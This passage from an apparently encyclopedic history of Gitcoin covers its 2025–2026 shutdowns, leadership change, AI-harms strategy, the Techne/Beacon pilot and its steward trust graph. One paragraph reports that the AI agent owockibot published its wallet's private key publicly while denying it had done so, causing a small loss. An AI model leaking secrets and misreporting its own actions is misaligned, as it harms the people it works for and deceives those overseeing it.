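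He pitched the fund into early 2026 but failed to attract any new institutional investors. Later that year he announced in the same forum thread that Allo.Capital was closing, writing that "It didn't work". He blamed weak products, a terrible market for crypto funds, a fund too small to matter to the companies it wanted to back, and a brand that meant nothing outside crypto. He also wrote that rebuilding Gitcoin had become a full-time job and kept him from concentrating on raising money. The lesson he drew was to choose one thing and keep at it for a decade rather than "pivot every six months".

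The remaining money went back to the two investors, Gitcoin and Protocol Labs (the company that created the Filecoin storage network). Gitcoin's share arrived on 23 October 2026. Owocki did not give the amount, so the size of Gitcoin's loss is unknown.

### Grants Lab and "Composting Gitcoin 2.0"

Gitcoin's own software business failed sooner. In early 2024 the DAO moved most of its grants technology into a unit called Grants Lab, which ran programmes for other blockchains, including Optimism, Polygon and Filecoin. On 25 April 2025, less than eight weeks after the Allo transfer, Gitcoin announced that it would close the unit at the end of May. *Gitcoin to Shut Down Grants Lab* (Squiffs, 2025) and The Block's *Ethereum public goods funding protocol Gitcoin winding down its software division* reported the decision that day.

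The interim executive director, who signs as Rena, said that Gitcoin as a whole earned about $1 million a year and spent about $3 million. The Allo request was therefore equal to about two years' revenue. Owocki wrote that Grants Lab had no clear path to profit and that the decision was among the hardest since Gitcoin began. Staff received a month's pay, plus another month for each year they had worked there. Grants Stack went offline with the unit, and at least one user found out when his project's page showed an error message.

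Spending had once been far higher. In his *[temp check] gtc retrospective*, Owocki wrote of "the $1.2million/mo spend that turned into (what exactly??)". He gave no breakdown, as one reply pointed out, but an older budget makes the figure believable. Allo, then a DAO workstream, planned to spend $2.8 million over two seasons. Its 60-day reserve was a third of that sum, so the two seasons lasted about six months and Allo alone budgeted roughly $470,000 a month.

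Owocki gave his explanation that spring in *Composting Gitcoin 2.0*, a post he invited others to answer. Gitcoin 1.0 was the company of 2017 to 2021, and Gitcoin 2.0 was the DAO that followed. The DAO had spread itself over many businesses and never made a profit. He wanted to break it down and use what was left to build a third version.

In the post, he gently asked members not to look for culprits, but he was blunter in a long comment underneath. He wrote that the DAO had copied the structure of a company, with reporting lines and something close to full-time employees, and then added votes and forum debates on top. This gave it "the overhead of decentralization without its benefits", and decisions that could have taken hours took months. It had tried to reinvent its product and its governance at the same time, and had built worse software than its competitors, more slowly and at a much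 higher cost.

He also criticized the "regen" ethos he had promoted in *GreenPilled*, writing that it had "diluted our focus and confused our users" and drawn Gitcoin into the culture wars. He still valued the ideas, but wanted Gitcoin to return to open-source software and Ethereum's most serious problems. His concession was close to what CoinDesk's reporter had suggested two years earlier, that the movement was better at describing large changes than at making them.

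A regular donor who posts as DistributedDoge also complained that the DAO had designed elaborate structures that hardly anyone wanted to join, and had let down good contributors when money for promised rounds did not appear. Owocki disputed that anyone had promised those rounds, saying that only a vote could commit the treasury. Another past contributor, rohit, argued that Gitcoin had always been good at inventing things but bad at running them at scale, and should stick to inventing.

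In 2026 some members blamed Gitcoin's troubles on the collapse of the whole market for funding public goods, and Owocki partly agreed. The collapse explains the lack of revenue better than it explains the problems with the software. Köppelmann and Mihal were complaining about the product in 2023, and by Owocki's account competitors were building better tools for less. He admitted that "we were hopelessly naive about how to make a DAO that actually worked". He had been chief executive when Gitcoin launched the DAO, so the original design was largely his responsibility, though others ran it for most of the years when it was spending the money.

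### Executive steward

In August 2025 Rena proposed handing the leadership back to Owocki, in a post titled *The final boss of Passing the Torch*. Token holders could ratify him as "Leader of Gitcoin" or vote to hire a new executive director. There was no rival candidate. When voting closed on 27 August, 73.5 per cent of the tokens cast were in favour, 26.5 per cent were abstentions, and 53 tokens out of about six million were against. In a discussion reply that was evidently his, Owocki stressed that he would be executive director of the Gitcoin Foundation and that the DAO would keep its own leaders.

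By early 2026 Owocki's title was executive steward. In *Gitcoin DAO 2026 Budget Request*, Mathildadv.eth described the organisation as a "founder-stewarded, lean network" and asked for about $1.05 million for the year. By Owocki's figure, the DAO had once spent more than that in a month. At the end of 2025 the DAO had $17 million in its treasury and two full-time people, Owocki and Mathilda, who ran the grants programme.

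Owocki had therefore taken almost exactly the job he had ruled out two years before. In 2023 he had said that the plan for Gitcoin would not be his vision, but the proposal that members approved in 2025 put him in charge of "vision and values". He was not a "dictator", because he had submitted to a vote and token holders still controlled the treasury. But the DAO had two full-time staff and no other candidate, so it had few ways to check him other than refusing him money.

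## An AI agent and a new direction for Gitcoin, 2026

Owocki started 2026 with a large treasury, one full-time colleague and no main product. He was also running owockibot, an AI agent (a program built on a language model that takes actions by itself). The agent had a bounty board that paid in digital dollars, draft designs for tracking the reputation of other agents, and its own token. *Mechanism Cartography*, published under both their names, argued that most funders have money but do not know how many ways there are to distribute it.

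The agent also controlled a crypto wallet. Anyone who knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can spend what is in it, and nobody can reverse the payment. In early February owockibot published its key in several public places, including a GitHub repository, while denying that it had done so. The loss came to about $2,100. According to MEXC's *Can AI agents protect private keys?*, it stayed small because the wallet held little, and the team disconnected the agent and said it would have no internet access. Kryll, a crypto trading platform, adds that the agent's token crashed and that Owocki halted its crypto operations to rebuild it with security first. Both accounts are second-hand, but they suggest that the small balance was the only safeguard that worked.

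### From twelve bets to one

In Gitcoin's *2026 strategy*, Owocki described his job as restoring Gitcoin as "the premier place where ethereum funds what matters". He wanted it to fund public goods and also to spot promising projects early enough to profit from them. Outside funders then supplied about half of the grant money and would later supply most of it. He planned to use the first quarter for cheap experiments with clear rules for stopping. In a comment on the year's budget request on Gitcoin's forum, he planned roughly 12 "venture scale bets" at about $25,000 each. He hoped one would do for 2026 what quadratic funding had done in 2021. The strategy did not mention the harms of AI.

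Few token holders were paying attention. The February budget vote needed 2.5 million votes to be valid but drew 18,840, as Gitcoin (2026) recorded on the voting site Tally. In March the same request passed with 4.17 million votes, including a million abstentions, according to Gitcoin's *REVOTE* (2026).

The twelve bets lasted less than six months. In *Q1 2026 Budget Report*, MathildaDV (2026) reported that Gitcoin had spent a third less than planned and was now convinced it needed a "repositioning" around the "AI livelihood crisis". In the second quarter, Gitcoin moved about $115,000 from the bets to building a single consumer product. In *Q2 2026 Budget Report*, MathildaDV (2026) called this the quarter when Gitcoin stopped experimenting and started building.

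### The four harms

In June, the Gitcoin team explained the new direction in *Funding What Matters in the Age of AI* (Gitcoin, 2026). They named four harms and proposed a kind of resilience against each. Owocki replied to the post that it was "the right read of the landscape".

| Harm | How it comes about | Proposed resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Skill erasure | Models take over more and more knowledge work | Economic: livelihoods that do not compete with a model on speed or price |
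| Cognitive atrophy | People who hand their thinking to AI lose the ability to judge for themselves | Cognitive: practice in thinking without an assistant |
| Collapse of shared truth | Generated content and recommendation systems fill every channel | Epistemic: tools for detecting fakes, and small networks of people who trust each other |
| Monopoly capture | A few AI labs and platforms stand between people and their work | Institutional: funding and governance that those companies cannot control |

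Gitcoin calls the relation between these harms a "ratchet". People who lose their jobs depend more on AI systems and platforms. That dependence weakens the judgement they would need to notice that a few companies control their choices. Those companies flood the information channels, which makes it harder to organise against them, and with fewer alternatives more people lose their jobs. Each link is plausible, but the post's figures bear mainly on the first harm. They are layoff counts, such as 8,000 at Meta and 1,100 at Cloudflare, which alone do not show how many of the jobs went to AI. The claim that the cycle "only turns one way" is also too strong, because if it were true, the team's aim of funding resilience would be pointless.

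The team rejected the usual remedies. Basic income paid by the companies that displaced the workers "pays the bills" but gives those workers no say over the technology. Retraining takes perhaps 18 months, and by then AI may be able to do the new job too. The post instead argues for resilience, which it calls a public good. It describes the problem as one of coordination, which Gitcoin had spent eight years learning to solve.

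Only part of this argument follows. A free tool for detecting fake videos is a public good in the ordinary sense, but a laid-off worker's new income is not, since most of the benefit is hers. The harms also differ. Monopoly capture is partly a coordination failure, because each user stays on a platform because the others do, even if all would prefer to leave together. But when a firm replaces its staff with a cheaper model, the firm gains and the staff lose, and better coordination need not resolve that conflict of interest.

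Even where the harm is a coordination failure, quadratic funding helps only if there are projects to support, donors who know them and a sponsor to pay the match. It could help pay for detection tools, research or mutual-aid groups, but it gives companies no reason to keep their staff and doesn't reduce an AI lab's market power. It also depends on telling real donors from fake ones, which gets harder as AI makes convincing fake people easier to create. In a forum discussion about local projects that summer, Owocki wrote that quadratic funding tends to reward whoever already has an audience, which he called "backwards" for finding work that nobody has noticed.

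The team also overstated its record. The June post credits Gitcoin Grants alone with over $60 million, but the yearly figures up to 2022 support $38 million. A month later, the team claimed "nine figures", or at least $100 million, for quadratic funding, though Owocki's own highest total for Gitcoin is $72 million.

In his reply to the June post, Owocki said he would buy more GTC on the open market, publish a framework for funding resilience by the third quarter, and create "one front door for people who are scared about AI". He also wanted five to ten new stewards who "feel the four harms in their bones", each with 500,000 to a million delegated votes.

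### From displaced professionals to mothers

In July Gitcoin (2026) published a long plan, *The First-Principles Theory of Change*. It starts with a 38-year-old marketing manager who loses her job to an AI model that costs $20 a month. A new platform would help her through the next seven days by pointing her to local gigs, temporary work and places to learn. She would then join a small group of people in the same position, and such groups would eventually gain influence in city politics. The long-term goal was a coalition of mayors strong enough to bargain with the technology companies.

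The diagnosis had changed since June. In the new version, AI was accelerating an older problem, the "network monopoly", in which a few platforms control markets, media and social life, and job losses were a "late-stage symptom". On this view, a retrained worker would still depend on the same three or so companies, so a plan that only found people jobs would not address the cause. The change made the project less dependent on forecasts about AI but put Gitcoin in competition with LinkedIn, Facebook and Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods.

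In the plan, the team openly stated that it knew of no platform that had turned short-term help into lasting civic participation on a large scale. One of the plan's nine case studies is the Listings Project, a newsletter of housing and jobs whose staff have checked every entry by hand. It has kept its readers' trust for over twenty years but has not produced any collective action. Nextdoor had $258 million in revenue in 2025 but lost $54 million, and it mostly gets people to read about crime. The best precedent is Buy Nothing, whose members give things to their neighbours. It spread to millions of people because it required only one very simple act and built on the social ties they already had on Facebook.

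Gitcoin also set out the case against building anything. It had a working method for distributing money and a matching pool of about $10 million, but "zero consumer-product track record". It could instead run funding rounds for existing mutual-aid groups and job centres. The team called this "the strongest alternative on the board" but put it second, because moving money to organisations does not change what individuals do. This answers much of the question that the June post left open, since it suggests that Gitcoin's existing tools are not enough without the app. Eight years of running grants rounds are little evidence that Gitcoin can make an app people want.

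The main test was the share of new users who take one verified action offline within a week. The team wrote that "a metric that cannot fail is useless", but left the required share as "X%", to be settled later. Allo.Capital's 2025 funding request had a similar gap.

The next budget request extended the plan beyond displaced professionals to almost everyone. Gitcoin (2026) described an app to help people spend more time and money near home. When a user opened Amazon, the app might suggest a local shop that stocked the item, and when she opened Facebook, the app might show who was meeting nearby that night. The July plan had cited Patch, a local news company that lost at least $200 million by expanding to about 900 sites, as a reason to prove the idea in one city first. The budget request instead called for "many cities from day one (or very early)", on the grounds that single-city products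 cannot compete.

The first pilot, Beacon, narrowed the audience again, to affluent mothers in one unnamed city. It was to help them arrange activities and share recommendations within circles they trusted, according to *Transition Stewards Meetings*, a set of notes that doesn't record who said what. The July plan had scored possible starting points against seven criteria. Jobs did well on six. Of the two categories closest to Beacon, childcare was weak on two criteria and events on four. Mothers may still be a sensible choice, because they already belong to local networks and could spread an app quickly. But the pilot would show little about whether the platform can help people who have lost jobs to AI.

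The most detailed criticism came from an outsider who had seen Gitcoin's advertisement for a head of growth. The critic argued that parents who message each other about homework may not want to be friends, and that a mother with one free hour may prefer to sleep or see a friend she already has. A meeting of six mothers and ten children would count as a success in the app's figures even if everyone went home more tired. The mother with the most contacts can best spread the app but probably needs it least. The critic asked whether Gitcoin was testing if mothers are easy to reach or if they need more local company, and what result would make Gitcoin give up on them.

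Others asked why Gitcoin should build the app at all. A member of another decentralised organisation, who was working on a local volunteering project called City/Sync, suggested that Gitcoin find and support people who already had local projects. Owocki replied that Gitcoin was leaning towards doing one thing well, since its bottleneck was reaching users rather than building software. He also asked for five examples of such projects, and the member supplied them.

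The project's working name was Techne, from the Greek root of "technology". Users would see no tokens or crypto vocabulary, because the team feared that people would leave if they looked up the project and found a history of tokens. A non-profit would deal with donors for a similar reason. At one steward meeting, participants also questioned whether local is always better. Small communities can be unequal or unsafe, and the internet can be a relief for people whose neighbours shun them.

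### Six months of money

Gitcoin asked the DAO for $1,182,814 to cover July to December, more than twice the roughly $516,000 in the original plan. The largest items were $512,000 for staff, $460,000 for consultants and $180,000 for podcasts and marketing. Planned spending was about $210,000 a month, compared with $78,000 in the first half of the year.

On 23 July the operating treasury held $6.9 million, enough for about three years at the new rate of spending. The matching pool held another $10.2 million, reserved for public goods, and was to pay for a funding round in the pilot city in October.

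The request called this a "$1M bet" with an "expected value" of $30 million in new donations. That misuses the term, since a one-in-ten chance of raising $30 million would have an expected value of $3 million, which would still justify the spending. The steward notes give a range of $10 million to $30 million, to be raised through an unnamed adviser's contacts.

Owocki supported the request on the condition that, by the end of the year, it produced "tangible fundraise momentum" and a successful campaign showing that people wanted the product. If it did, he expected to commit further in early 2027. If not, he thought Gitcoin would probably abandon the plan. Under the stricter July plan, Gitcoin would start winding the project down unless a lead funder gave at least $10 million by the December board meeting. In another thread, Owocki set himself the goal of a seven-figure donation by December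 2027, which was less money and a year later than the July plan required. The July plan also counted only signed commitments, so that friendly meetings would not be mistaken for momentum.

The request passed, and Gitcoin moved the money. One supporter agreed that it was better to spend now and fail early, but doubted that people would organise online by place rather than by shared interest.

### Stewards who could outvote the founder

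In July Owocki proposed a group of "transitionary stewards" to oversee the change. He wrote in *[temp check] transitionary stewards cohort* (2026) that his team "shouldn't grade its own homework". Stewards would work about three hours a month for a year and receive a fixed payment regardless of how they voted. The DAO would release money in instalments, so the stewards could object before the next one.

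He chose the first stewards himself. MathildaDV replied that legitimacy required independence from the internal team, including her, and asked who would choose the stewards. Another member warned against people "whose names lend credibility to decisions already made", and thought three hours a month would not be enough to know when to step in. Some stewards wanted a chief executive with a board that challenged him, and one wanted to close the DAO.

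Owocki's longer-term answer was a trust graph, a map of who vouches for whom. As he explained in *Trust graphs and transitionary stewards* (2026), it would start with about five people he trusted, who could then endorse others. Every night, software would turn the endorsements into voting weights and redistribute the votes he controlled accordingly. If he had two million votes to pass on and the graph gave three stewards 50, 30 and 20 per cent, they would cast 1,000,000, 600,000 and 400,000 votes. Members who stopped taking part would gradually lose weight.

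He had influence over roughly two million GTC, close to the 2.5 million needed for a valid vote in February. A shared account with another 12.5 million might join the scheme. He would keep voting with his own tokens, but by July 2027 the graph was to hold more votes than he did, so it "can outvote me". He called such a system "extitutional", meaning it has networks instead of walls, and rated Gitcoin 0 per cent extitutional in July 2026. The targets were 25 per cent in December and 75 per cent the following July. The percentages were based on a rough judgement of who holds power, who can join and how much information is public.

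A reader asked what would happen if the graph held no real power by December, how Owocki would deal with cliques, and how anyone would measure whether the stewards were holding the team accountable. Owocki answered that GTC holders could still vote as before, and that he did not yet know how to measure the last point. His post had listed fake accounts among the dangers, but he now dismissed them because a new identity brings no bonus. He is right if endorsers can only divide a fixed amount of weight, since splitting one account into ten then gains nothing. But if each endorsement adds weight, a trusted member could multiply that weight through fake accounts.

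Owocki treated cliques as a lower priority than building. He wrote that the DAO had worried about them from 2021 to 2025 and ended up "spending $25m on a product almost no one wanted". That is a fair argument for building first, but it also means that the checks on his power would arrive after most of the experiment's money had been spent. In *TEMP CHECK* (2026), an August post on legitimacy, he acknowledged that much of the stewards' voting power still came from people around him.

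### "7 for 7"

The stewards' first task was to discuss Owocki's review of the token years, *[temp check] gtc retrospective*. He compared the DAO's record with the promises in its 2021 launch video, such as funding public goods and handing control to the community, and scored it "7 for 7 on the letter of it". He gave only partial credit for the spirit, and described layoffs, broken friendships and civil wars over budgets. He also regretted that Gitcoin had lost its lead in a market it created.

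The weakest part concerns the token's price. Owocki argued that GTC had promised no economic value and was therefore "down only in vibes", though he acknowledged holders' pain. Yet a pitch in the July plan's thread cites, as one reason to back Gitcoin, that he had built it from nothing to a market value of $2 billion, counting every token that would ever exist. By the same measure GTC was now worth $6 million to $7 million, less than half of what the treasury held. Any assessment of his record that includes the peak should also include the fall of more than 99 per cent. The team was also considering buying back tokens with treasury funds, if it legally could. That would tend to benefit anyone who held GTC, including Owocki if he had made the purchases he announced in June.

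Several replies were warm. A longtime contributor thought the review should cover the loss of talented people as well as the money. In the most pointed reply, a reader asked for data on holders' losses, a breakdown of the $1.2 million a month the DAO had once spent, and the number of people who used Allo Protocol and Passport. Owocki said he would support someone with data skills who gathered the numbers, "especially" those on adoption. The reader then asked whether that included spending and holders' losses, and offered to help.

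### October to December

In October Gitcoin announced that Techne had "a Name, a Pilot, and a Launch Date" and relabelled its June and July posts as Techne updates. According to Gitcoin's forum index, the busiest new topic by the end of November was love.fund, a pilot for pooling people's commitments, with 69 replies. Members were also debating a partnership on a crowdfunding app that would earn revenue, and a "decision map" for Techne in 2027 that covered evidence, funding and a possible spin-out. The trust graph was still under discussion in mid-November, a few weeks before its first checkpoint. As of 5 December 2026, the results of the Beacon pilot and the outcome of the December review are unknown.
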